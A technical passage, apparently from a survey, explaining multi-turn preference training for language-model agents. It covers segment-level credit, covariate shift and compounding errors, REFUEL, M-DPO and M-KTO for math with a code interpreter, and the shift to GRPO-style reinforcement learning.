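| ALFWorld, seen | 67.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 73.6 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, reward | 60.6 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, reward | 66.7 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 70.4 |

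HPL's large gains are all on the household tasks. Removing the group loss hurt more than removing either of the other two preference losses, but the order of training also matters. In a separate set of runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, HPL averaged about 4 points more than IPR across all the tests, and mixing all the groups together from the start removed about 2.5 of those points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mixing them removed about 1.2 of HPL's 3.2-point lead.

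GPT-4o divided the expert runs into groups for the results above. Cutting the runs every three actions worked nearly as well, averaging 66.3 compared with 67.3 for GPT-4o's groups, and did better on the seen household tasks (85.7).

Gao and colleagues also argue mathematically that groups can have much lower variance than the other units with almost no extra bias. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, their β of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, their formula gives a group length of 39 turns, but ALFWorld runs stop at 30. A γ closer to 1, which they say suits these tasks, makes the groups even longer. The theorem therefore doesn't justify groups of about three actions, and the support for them comes from the experiments.

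Their figures show that fine-grained labels can require many more model calls without much change in scores. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, ETO needed about 30,000 calls to generate its data, and the step-level part of IPR needed about 750,000. ETO scored 65.5 on seen tasks and 66.4 on unseen ones, while IPR scored 65.2 and 66.7. HPL's groups needed roughly 200,000 calls, not counting the data for its other two losses.

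### How routine turns add noise

Many of an agent's turns have little effect on the result. For example, when a coding agent looks into a failing test, whether it runs all the tests or only that one matters far less than which file it chooses to change. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a state routine if every action that the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and critical otherwise. The decision density ρ is the average share of critical states in a run.

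They study reinforcement learning rather than DPO and compare two ways of assigning credit. A trajectory-level method gives every turn of a run the same score, based on the final reward. A turn-level method gives each turn its own advantage, which is zero for routine turns. Under the first method, a routine turn is rewarded in good runs and penalized in bad ones. These updates cancel on average, but in any finite sample they add noise, and the noise grows with the square root of the number of routine turns. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore better for the turn-level method by a factor proportional to

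1 / √ρ

If one turn in ten is critical, the factor is about 3.2. Since averaging over n runs reduces noise by a factor of √n, the trajectory-level method would need about ten times as many runs to compensate.

This assumes that the advantage estimates are exact. If their error has variance σ², on the scale used in the analysis, the factor becomes 1/√(ρ + σ²). With ρ = 0.1, an error variance of 0.4 lowers the factor from 3.2 to 1.4. Fine-grained credit therefore helps most when few turns matter and the estimates are accurate, and much less in long runs where most turns matter.

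Pernot and Retault tested the formula in an artificial environment of doors and corridors. When the share of critical turns fell from 1 to 1/51, the turn-level method's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio grew from 2.3 to 17.4, a factor of 7.6, compared with the predicted 7.1. The effect on learning was smaller. The trajectory-level method needed about twice as many training steps as the turn-level method at the lowest share of critical turns, and the same number at the highest. Pernot and Retault did not test real language-model agents, for which nobody has measured ρ.

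The argument also holds for the first update of trajectory-level DPO if both runs come from the current model, because the label then depends only on the two final scores. After that, the size of each update also depends on the log-ratios of the routine turns, so the cancellation is no longer exact. The argument fails from the start if an expert wrote all the preferred runs, as in HPL. The model then learns the expert's habits in routine turns too, whether or not they help.

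One-turn training doesn't avoid the problem either, because a pair that branches at a routine turn gets its label by luck.

### Choosing the unit

Developers can choose between one turn and a segment by checking where failed runs go wrong. For a sample of failed runs, they can continue each run ten times from the end of every turn, using the current model, and record how often it succeeds. If the success rate falls from 60% to 20% after a single turn, a one-turn pair at that point is the natural choice. If it falls gradually over three or four turns, a segment is more likely to capture the cause. With ten continuations, the standard error of each success rate is up to 16 percentage points, so a small drop in a single run may be due to chance.

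The same continuations can label segments. A developer can continue both runs several times from the states where their segments end, and keep the pair only if the preferred run clearly does better. In theory, the two segments then don't have to be the same length, but the rejected one should not be consistently longer until the collapse is explained. Logging the average log-probability of the preferred turns during training would give an early warning of collapse.

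Training on whole runs is still a good choice when most turns matter, when runs are short or when generating extra continuations takes too much time or compute. It may also be the only choice for recorded conversations with people, since nobody can go back to an earlier message and ask the same person to continue from there.

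## Covariate shift: when the model meets conversations it was not trained on

Recorded conversations also have the drawback that another model, or an older version of the same one, usually wrote the assistant's turns. In use, the trained model continues conversations it has partly written itself, and these may look quite different. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the model meets in use is called covariate shift.

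Suppose that in every recorded dialogue with a train passenger, the assistant asks about a later train before it quotes any rules. The trained model instead starts by quoting the wrong rule, and the passenger objects. The data contain no examples of an assistant responding to a correction, so the model is more likely to make another mistake here than in a familiar situation. If it defends the wrong rule, the conversation moves even further from the data.

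### How errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for models that learn by copying an expert. Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but these models' own actions determine their later inputs. Ross and Bagnell showed that errors compound and that the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

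A calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per turn of leaving familiar states and never returns. The chance that it stays in familiar states for 20 turns is 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, so a third of runs leave them. Over 40 turns, 55% do. If every turn from the departure onwards is wasted, the average run loses 3.7 turns out of 20, or 12.8 out of 40. Doubling the length multiplies the loss by about 3.5, because a longer run has more chances to go wrong and more turns left to lose. A model that recovered immediately after each departure would lose an average of only 0.4 turns out of 20, or 0.8 out of 40.

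Quadratic growth is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the classical bound as the range of the total reward, times the number of steps, times the average error per step. The bound is quadratic when every step can earn a reward, because the range then also grows with the number of steps. A dialogue with a single final reward can lose that reward only once. In the calculation above, the share of failed runs rises from 33% to 55%, which is less than double.

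Foster and colleagues also prove a bound that does not grow with length when the expert is deterministic, the range of the total reward is fixed, and the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for fine-tuning language models. The proof requires the same parameters to be used at every step, as they are in a language model, and assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A 7-billion-parameter model that copies a much larger one may be unable to do this, and some error per turn then remains however many examples it gets.

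Measurements on language-model agents show drift. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared two software agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert whose runs they had learned to copy. They represented the history at each turn as a vector and measured the distance between the agents' histories and the expert's. This distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. A larger distance does not necessarily mean a worse history, since a different but equally good approach to a bug would also increase it.

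*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour more directly, by sampling runs from a 4-billion-parameter student model and comparing its token probabilities along those runs with its teacher's. During fine-tuning on the teacher's runs, the average KL divergence first fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. The later training had made the student less like the teacher in situations the student itself created.

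### Why an exact loss does not solve the problem

An exact loss leads to the best policy only if the data cover the replies and states that matter. A real dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, and the loss has no term for the rest. The model's probabilities in those missing conversations depend on how its training generalizes. In last-reply DPO, for example, the partition function cancels exactly, but the model may never have trained on a history like the one it has just produced.

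Fresh data can't fix an incorrect loss either. In the earlier example with openings A and B, the summed loss trains the model to pick A 44.7% of the time whether the runs come from the reference policy or from the current model.

Preference training also causes some of the shift. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, its conversations become less like those in a fixed dataset. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

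### Changing who wrote the history

Gao and colleagues, who developed REFUEL, tested how much the source of the conversations matters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user for methods that needed one, and a reward model supplied the scores. Each trained model then held five-turn dialogues with the simulated user, and GPT-4 compared these with the original model's dialogues on 500 test prompts. A 50% win rate means no improvement over the original.

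| Method | Earlier turns from | Compared replies from | Turns trained | Average win rate | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset | Dataset | Last | 45.8% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| DPO | Dataset | Current model | Last | 51.6% | 56.2% | 48.8% |
| DPO | Current model | Current model | Last | 53.7% | 56.8% | 52.4% |
| DPO | Dataset | Current model | Any | 52.7% | 57.4% | 49.2% |
| REFUEL, round 1 | Current model | Current model | Any | 56.3% | 54.6% | 59.4% |
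| REFUEL, round 2 | Current model | Current model | Any | 56.6% | 55.2% | 58.6% |

Fresh replies helped DPO most, adding 5.9 points on average. Fresh histories added another 2.0 points on average and 3.6 at turn 5. Training on every turn while keeping the recorded histories added 1.1 points on average, but only 0.4 at turn 5.

With 500 prompts, the win rate at each turn has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the DPO results alone are weak evidence for fresh histories. But fresh histories also helped two other algorithms that trained on the last reply, raising the average win rate from 44.3% to 48.0% for RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method, and from 51.5% to 54.2% for REBEL, which fits differences in reward.

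Several things changed at once in the experiment, although it is meant to vary one factor at a time. Only 3% of the dialogues with recorded histories had five turns, compared with 20% of those with fresh histories, so training on fresh histories gave the model far more practice at long conversations. The fresh histories also came from the same simulated user as the test. The fully offline version had 205,000 training examples, while the others had about 64,000. Across the DPO versions, β ranged from 0.03 to 0.3.

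A second experiment removed the advantage of training with the same simulated user that appears in the test. The user's messages came from existing datasets in a fixed order, regardless of the model's replies. Training on fresh histories raised REBEL's win rate from 79.6% to 80.2% on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and from 70.4% to 73.4% on UltraInteract. REFUEL reached 82.8% and 79.6%, respectively. But a scripted user cannot react to a mistake, so this experiment leaves out one of the main ways that errors build up.

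Gao and colleagues attribute the baselines' falling win rates over a conversation to covariate shift. That may be partly right, but the win rate of the original Llama-3.1-70B, which was not trained on these dialogues, also fell, from 70.4% at turn 1 to 55.4% at turn 5. A falling win rate is therefore not enough to show covariate shift. The effects may also differ in size for current systems, because the models and the judge date from 2024 or earlier and five turns is short for an agent.

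### How REFUEL works

REFUEL combines fresh histories with training on every turn. It builds its pairs by branching, as described earlier, and the current model writes both the turns before the branch (the roll-in) and the continuations. If replies y and y′ lead to final scores u and u′, the loss for the pair is

( β · [log-ratio of y − log-ratio of y′] − [u − u′] )²

The log-ratios here compare the new policy with the policy at the start of the round, π_k, which takes the place of the fixed reference policy. (The paper writes 1/η for β.)

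To derive this loss, let Q_k(s, y) be the average final score if the model gives reply y in state s and π_k writes its remaining turns. In each state, the new policy should maximize the average of Q_k minus β times its KL divergence from π_k. This is the single-reply problem again, with Q_k in place of the reward, so the same algebra gives

Q_k(s, y) = β · log-ratio of y + β log Z(s)

Both replies follow the same state, so subtracting one equation from the other removes Z(s):

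Q_k(s, y) − Q_k(s, y′) = β · [log-ratio of y − log-ratio of y′]

This works even when the user's replies are random, because Q_k already averages over everything the user might write later, and the equation contains no log-ratios or values from later states. The trajectory-level loss includes later turns, so the surprises enter it.

The exact value of Q_k is unknown, but the difference between the two final scores matches the difference in Q_k on average, which is enough for a squared-error loss. In the example with openings A and B, REFUEL therefore learns to pick A 56% of the time, as the best policy does.

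In longer conversations, one round does not produce the best policy, because Q_k assumes that the current policy writes all later turns. REFUEL therefore collects new conversations and repeats the update.

In the experiment above, the final REFUEL model had an average win rate of 56.6%. At turn 5 it reached 58.6%, which was 6.2 points above the best DPO result. It also beat the 70-billion-parameter model at turns 4 and 5, although the larger model had a higher average, at 61.2%. Training on every turn does not explain all of REFUEL's advantage over DPO, because REBEL reached 57.8% at turn 5 when trained on only the last reply, with fresh histories. REBEL uses the same squared loss as REFUEL. REFUEL's lead over REBEL was larger at turns 3 and 4, at nearly five points.

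Repeating the update can also push the policy too far towards high-reward replies. REBEL and REFUEL measure the penalty from the latest policy, so each round applies the reward again. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. With two replies, rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the better reply has a probability of 73% after one round, 88% after two and 99.3% after five. This is fine if the only aim is the highest score, but risky if the reward model has flaws. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping the original reference policy or subtracting the reward that the policy has already learned. For the Helpful and Harmless data, Gao and colleagues did add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

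### What the data must cover

REFUEL's guarantee compares its policies with some other policy, π*, which need not be the best one. It requires two ratios to stay bounded in every round:

C_s = largest value of [probability that π* reaches s] / [probability that π_k reaches s]

C_y = largest value of π*(y|s) / π_k(y|s)

Suppose that the regression has an average squared error of at most ε on the current policy's own conversations. After K rounds with H turns per dialogue, at least one of the policies falls short of π* by no more than a constant times

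H/√K + H · √(C_s · C_y · ε)

The theorem also assumes a uniformly random starting policy and a suitable β. Because the experiment has only two rounds, the theorem helps identify which quantities matter but does not predict the result.

The guarantee includes coverage ratios because the error is small only on average over the model's own conversations. If π* reaches a state in 40% of its dialogues and the current model reaches it in 5%, errors in that state matter eight times as much for π* as they did in training. These ratios can multiply from turn to turn. If π* is twice as likely as the current model to choose each of its replies, C_s can reach 2⁴ = 16 by turn 5 and 2¹⁹, or about 520,000, by turn 20. The guarantee is therefore weak for long runs unless the model already produces good ones fairly often. It does not ensure that REFUEL will discover a strategy the model never tries.

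Offline training needs the same kind of coverage from a fixed dataset. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) measures how well a dataset covers a policy by dividing the policy's probability of giving a reply by the reply's probability in the data, then averaging this ratio over the policy's replies. Suppose there are only two possible replies. If the policy gives the first 90% of the time and it makes up 10% of the data, the average is about 8.1. If the proportions match, it is 1. The paper notes that an offline method can compete with any policy that the dataset covers well. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines coverage for pairs of replies, because each training example contains two.

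Kim and colleagues calculate how much fresh data can save. Write C for the coverage coefficient of the starting policy, R for a bound on the distance between the starting policy and the target, and ε for the error that remains after training. Without constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

offline: C/ε²

on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

For C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, this gives 100,000 comparisons offline and 4,900 on-policy. The omitted constants are large, so these are not realistic estimates of how much data is needed. Both methods need a first batch of around C comparisons because both start from the same policy. After that, on-policy DPO samples from a better policy, which makes the next batch more informative. An offline learner remains limited by the poor coverage of the original data.

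This analysis covers single replies, a simplified class of policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It supports collecting new data during training but does not show how large the saving would be in a 20-turn conversation. Kim and colleagues also suggest using larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. They show that mixing the current policy's replies with a carefully designed fixed set can remove the dependence on C and reach the target in two rounds. Constructing that set requires known features for all possible replies, so the method is hard to apply directly to conversations.

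### Does DMPO reduce compounding errors?

Shi and colleagues argue that DMPO's penalty on the occupancy measure steers the model back towards familiar states after a mistake, whereas the usual penalty leaves it to choose almost at random in unfamiliar ones. They borrow the idea from imitation learning, where matching the expert's occupancy measure encourages a learner to return to the expert's path.

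The argument doesn't carry over well to the final loss. DMPO's loss includes only the turns in its recorded pairs, so it cannot directly teach the model what to do in states outside the data. It differs from the plain sum only in how it weights those turns. The penalty also compares the model with the reference policy, which is the fine-tuned model. If the reference policy drifts into bad states, staying close to its occupancy measure preserves some of that drift.

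The data may help more than the constraint. The rejected runs come from the fine-tuned model, so they contain some of its mistakes and the states that follow. But the preferred runs come from an expert that started from the beginning, so the model learns to make its bad turns less likely without seeing a good reply in the same state. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs has the same benefit and limitation.

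Shi and colleagues report only average final rewards, and they take DMPO's improvement over supervised fine-tuning as a sign of fewer compounding errors. But DMPO's extra weight on early turns might help the model avoid the first mistake, which would also raise the reward. A direct test would insert the same mistake into successful runs and count how often each model recovers, as Ko and colleagues did when they compared DDO with DPO.

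### Signs of the problem and what to do about it

One warning sign of covariate shift is that the model gets better at ranking held-out pairs while its success in live conversations stalls or falls. Another is that it repeats itself or defends an error after a user corrects it. Neither sign is conclusive, because a flawed reward or a hard task can cause the same problems.

A more specific test compares the trained model with a stronger one. Both models finish conversations from states in the middle of the trained model's own runs and from states at the same turns of recorded runs. The stronger model will probably do better in both cases, but if its lead is much larger from the trained model's own states, covariate shift is a likely cause. If both models fail from those states, an earlier mistake may already have made success impossible, and training should focus on preventing that mistake.

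The easiest remedy is to keep the recorded histories but sample both replies from the current model. This requires a way to score single replies, but not a simulated user. Stopping training earlier or raising β is also easy, and a few live tests during training can show when to stop. If the model is already in use, its recent conversations provide histories with real users' reactions, although these also match the model's behavior less closely as training continues.

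Generating new histories requires one simulated conversation for each training example, and REFUEL adds a second continuation from the chosen turn. Gao and colleagues report two hours of training per round on eight H100 GPUs for 64,000 dialogues. The extra computation is justified mainly when errors appear late in conversations and the simulated user behaves realistically. If the simulated user is unrealistic, the model learns to handle states that real users would never create.

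When the model rarely recovers by itself, a stronger expert model can show it how. Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each software task and hand over to the expert at a random turn. They kept the corrected runs that passed the tests and trained only on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% before this training and 36.0% after further training on 3,000 complete expert runs. With 961 corrected runs and 2,000 complete expert runs, it solved 40.0%. Excluding the student's turns from the training loss was essential here, since the score was only 31.8% when they trained on those turns too.

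DAgger (dataset aggregation) asks an expert, or teacher, for the right action in every state the student visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the method with a guarantee that applies to the states the learned policy produces. Li and colleagues adapted it by letting the teacher take some turns, fewer as training went on, so that a weak student did not spend its early runs in states it had little chance of recovering from. Their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8% of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.2% after on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own tokens. Training this way requires a call to the teacher at every turn.

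Both methods train on the expert's turns with a supervised loss. Their data could also provide DPO pairs in which the expert's turn is preferred to the student's. Both turns would follow the same state, so the partition function would cancel. Neither group tested this, and the expert's turn is not always better for a student that has to finish the task alone. To check the label before training, one could have the student continue from each turn and compare the results.

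## Training in rounds: mathematics with a code interpreter

Training in rounds limits covariate shift by sampling new runs from the latest model before each round. Xiong and colleagues trained models this way in 2024 to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Their scores are now out of date, but the procedure is still a useful template because the paper gives nearly every setting and a program can label the runs by checking the final answer.

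### The procedure

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 510,000 solutions that combine text with Python code. They then took 60,000 training problems, made by rewording and varying problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems in fields such as algebra and geometry). They split these into three sets without overlap, one for each round. A round has seven steps:

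1. Sample 30 runs for each problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. In the first round, a less fine-tuned version of the model supplies the 10.
2. Let each run take up to six turns. In each turn, the model either writes code and then sees its output, or gives a final answer.
3. Sort the runs into correct and incorrect by their final answers.
4. Remove likely lucky guesses, meaning correct runs in which the last piece of code failed and the model ignored the error. Also remove runs longer than 2,048 tokens.
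5. For each problem, pick one correct and one incorrect run at random. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, because some problems have no correct run.
6. Train on the pairs for at most one pass, with the interpreter's output masked. Test the model on reserved problems every 50 steps and keep the best version, which usually appears after 150 to 600 steps.
7. Use the result as the current model and the reference policy for the next round.

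The filter in step 4 is needed because a model can memorize an answer and give it after faulty reasoning. The filter catches only guesses that follow a code error, so some bad solutions will remain among the preferred runs.

The interpreter reruns all the earlier code before each new piece, so its output normally depends only on the conversation. This makes the summed loss exact, as explained earlier. In round k, the M-DPO loss for one pair is

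loss = −log σ( β · [R(correct run) − R(incorrect run)] )

R(run) = sum over the model's turns of log[π(yₜ|sₜ) / πₖ₋₁(yₜ|sₜ)]

Here πₖ₋₁ is the model from the previous round, and β is 0.1. The researchers masked the interpreter's output by setting the labels of those tokens to −100, a value that common training libraries ignore. All three rounds took one to two days on eight A100 GPUs, with a second machine for sampling and testing.

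### M-KTO, for runs without a partner

M-DPO needs a correct and an incorrect run of the same problem. M-KTO, a multi-turn version of KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each run. Let K be the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, summed over the turns of a run and averaged over runs that the policy samples. With equal weight on good and bad runs, as in the experiments, the loss is

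good run: 1 − σ( β · (R − K) )

bad run: 1 − σ( β · (K − R) )

The formula that Xiong and colleagues print multiplies R by β twice but K only once, which is probably a slip.

Before training, R and K are both 0, so every run has a loss of 0.5. Suppose β = 0.1 and K later reaches 1. A good run with R = +2 then has a loss of 1 − σ(0.1) = 0.475, and a bad run with R = −1 has a loss of 1 − σ(0.2) = 0.450.

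K takes the place of the missing second run. For the best policy and repeatable observations, βR equals a run's reward minus V(s₁), the soft value of the problem. Averaging this over the policy's own runs of that problem shows that βK equals the average reward minus V(s₁). Subtracting one from the other removes V(s₁):

β · (R − K) = reward − average reward on this problem

M-KTO uses one K for all problems, so this holds only approximately in practice.

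M-KTO suits data with only one labeled run per problem, such as a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It can also use problems that the model always or never solves, which M-DPO has to discard. The experiments did not test these advantages, because both methods trained on one correct and one incorrect run per problem. With these pairs, M-DPO did better on one of four base models and scored within a point of M-KTO on the other three. M-DPO is therefore a sensible default when pairs are available.

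### Results in 2024

These are the percentages of test problems that Gemma-1.1-7B solved after each kind of training:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| Iterative DPO without masking | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| M-KTO | 82.1 | 49.5 |
| M-DPO, round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| M-DPO, round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| M-DPO, round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
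| M-DPO with a fixed reference policy | 79.9 | 48.0 |

The first round of M-DPO produced well over half of the total improvement. The second round added 1.0 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH, and the third added 1.4 and 1.5. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on correct runs, gained much less, so the incorrect runs were useful. The standard error of each score is about 1 point on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

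Preference training made correct answers more frequent but did not noticeably widen the range of problems the model could solve. When each model had more than 16 attempts at a problem and needed only one success, the fine-tuned and preference-trained models performed about equally. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that using code extends what a model can solve. The two findings are compatible, since an interpreter may make new solutions possible and preference training may then help the model find them more reliably.

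### How much masking helps

Xiong and colleagues compared training with and without the mask for four base models, two losses and two test sets. Masking gave the higher score in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The average gain was 1.9 points for DPO and 0.9 for KTO. Many of these differences are too small to be convincing alone, but masking is unlikely to have scored higher every time by chance.

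The researchers' explanation is that badly written code can produce long, abnormal output, and that learning to predict such text harms the model's reasoning.

### Fixed or updated reference policy

If the reference policy stays fixed at the fine-tuned model π₀, every round has the same target. If it is updated instead, each round applies the reward again, as in REFUEL, and three exact rounds give the same policy as one round with β/3. The penalty still limits the size of each step but no longer keeps the model near π₀, so over many rounds the procedure maximizes the reward alone.

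Xiong and colleagues think updating the reference policy works well in mathematics because checking an answer is more reliable than scoring a chat reply. They also suspect that losing variety matters less because correct solutions are a small part of the possible texts. They expect a fixed reference policy to protect other abilities better, but they tested only mathematics, so they didn't measure how updating affects those abilities.

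The change in the objective probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy under a fixed reference policy already multiplies the odds of a correct run by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If π₀ solves a problem once in 30 attempts, that policy would solve it 99.9% of the time. The trained models were far below this limit.

Another possible cause is that a fixed reference policy makes later updates smaller. If a new pair resembles pairs from earlier rounds, the model already ranks it correctly and its margin is large from the start. A pair with a margin of 3 has about a tenth of the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 0. Updating the reference policy resets every margin to 0. Logging the margins at the start of each round would show whether they are already large.

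The comparison is also hard to interpret. Both versions use π₀ as the reference policy in the first round, so the procedure is the same in that round. The updated version scored 81.5 and 49.1 after that round, but the fixed version scored 79.9 and 48.0 after its last round. Either the later rounds made the fixed version worse, or two runs of the same training can differ by more than a point.

Updating the reference policy is a reasonable choice when a program can check the answers and the model has one narrow task. A fixed reference policy is safer if the reward comes from a flawed reward model or if the trained model must keep its other abilities.

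### Keeping the runs varied

The share of correct runs in the training samples rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, and the runs became more alike. Both changes leave fewer informative pairs. When all 30 runs came from the current model, the final scores were 83.1 and 49.5, and the third round did not improve the MATH score. Taking 10 of the 30 runs from the previous model raised the final scores to 83.9 and 51.2. Fully on-policy data is therefore not always best, though the previous model's runs are still far closer to the current policy than an old dataset.

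The choice of β involves a similar trade-off. A β of 0.01 gave the largest improvement in the first round but reduced variety, and the final scores were 81.7 and 50.1. With β = 0.5, each round changed the model less, and the final scores were 82.8 and 49.7.

Sampling 30 runs per problem was more than necessary. With 12, the scores were 83.5 and 51.2. With 6, they fell to 82.0 and 49.2, probably because 6 runs covered only 60% of the problems in the first round, compared with 83% for 12 runs and 92.5% for 30.

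Adding a supervised loss on the preferred runs, a common precaution against collapse, lowered the final scores to 81.7 and 49.5. The added loss helped only when the model had barely learned the task. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, one round of M-DPO reached 57.8 and 27.9 without the loss and 61.0 and 30.1 with it. For the well-trained model, lowering the learning rate was a better precaution. Its reasoning collapsed within a few steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶, but training was stable at 4 × 10⁻⁷.

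### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Research on this task has since moved largely to reinforcement learning. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) attributes the move to the fact that supervised fine-tuning ties a model to the patterns of tool use in its training data.

The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of runs for each problem and scores each run by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 runs are correct, each correct run scores +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of the model's tokens in each run in proportion to that run's score. When a group contains both correct and incorrect runs, GRPO can use all of them, while M-DPO uses only 2 of its 30. Problems on which all runs succeed or all fail provide no training signal for either method, and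 *AgentMath* (2025) removes them from its training batches.

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) applied GRPO to base models without supervised fine-tuning first. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.3% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. An existing model with the same base and tool solved 26.7%. Penalizing code that failed to run did not help, and the researchers suspect that the penalty encourages overly simple code.

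*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with PPO. On the same competition, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version trained by reinforcement learning without the interpreter scored 40.0%.

Both groups removed the KL penalty, which goes further than updating the reference policy, and masked the interpreter's output. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) also masks a calculator's output, so masking has carried over from preference training to reinforcement learning.

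Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, found that masking alone does not keep training stable over several turns. The masked output stays in the context and can differ greatly from the model's original training text. The model then writes more improbable tokens, which become part of the context for the next turn and eventually cause very large gradients. They therefore drop every run with a "void turn", one that contains neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer. With this filter, a 7-billion-parameter base model reached 50.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.6% for an earlier method that also started from a base model. The filter would be easy to apply to the rejected runs in M-DPO, but Xue and colleagues tested it only with reinforcement learning.

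By 2026, small models could solve nearly all the problems on the 2025 AIME. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a larger model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% and their 30-billion-parameter model 99.2%. Without tools, the original models had scored 82.5% and 88.8%.

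Their training collapsed when they split each batch of runs across four successive updates, so the later updates used runs from a slightly outdated model. Making one update per batch prevented the collapse. This result does not directly apply to M-DPO, which makes hundreds of updates per round on runs collected beforehand, because its loss does not assume that the current model generated them.

Newer work mostly refines GRPO. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) separates the decision to use code from its execution, and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) balances accuracy against the number of tool calls. The overview of tool-assisted reasoning in *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) consists almost entirely of reinforcement-learning systems. The newer systems score higher than M-DPO, but base models also improved greatly after 2024, so the difference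 in scores does not measure the advantage of reinforcement learning.

### What preference training is still used for

Preference training in rounds has continued on a smaller scale, often to shape how a model uses its tools. Chen, Dong and Dou (2025), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Tool-Light to avoid unnecessary tool calls. In their first pairs, the preferred run is correct and makes few calls, while the rejected run is incorrect and makes more. In later rounds, the pairs for hard problems instead have a long correct run as the preferred one and a short incorrect run as the rejected one, so that the model does not become too reluctant to use tools.

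Tool-Light averaged 58.0 over ten tests of mathematics and question answering, compared with 56.6 for Tool-Star, a similar system trained with reinforcement learning. On the six mathematics tests alone, Tool-Light averaged 63.8 and Tool-Star 62.3. Tool-Light also averaged higher than the paper's ToRL and ReTool baselines, but these were models fine-tuned on the outputs of the original systems.

The average was 57.9 after one round of the second stage and 58.0 after two, but fell to 54.1 after five. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful pairs ran out and the model overfitted. They reused the same problems in every round. The M-DPO procedure used new ones each time, which may have delayed such a decline. Picking either the preferred or the rejected runs at random, instead of selecting them carefully, also lowered the average by about four points.

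A single round can change how a model uses tools. In *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model choose between two solutions to each problem, one that used code only for arithmetic and one that turned the whole problem into a program. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and a fixed reference policy. The introduction describes a rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME as a gain in accuracy, but the results show that these figures are the share of answers containing code. The share of answers that both contained code and were correct rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, or from 2 problems to 8.

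On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, that share rose from 58.2% to 63.2%, and the use of code rose from 64.0% to 70.5%. About 90% of the answers with code were correct both before and after DPO, so on this test the training made the model use code more often but not more accurately.

For a new project with checkable answers and enough compute to keep sampling, reinforcement learning is the better-supported starting point. Preference pairs are more useful when several solutions are correct and the aim is to favour one kind, such as those with fewer tool calls. They also suit teams that can only collect runs in occasional large batches. In either case, testing on held-out problems after every round and keeping the earlier models is worthwhile, because the last round may not be the best.

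## Agents that browse, act in simulated homes and write software

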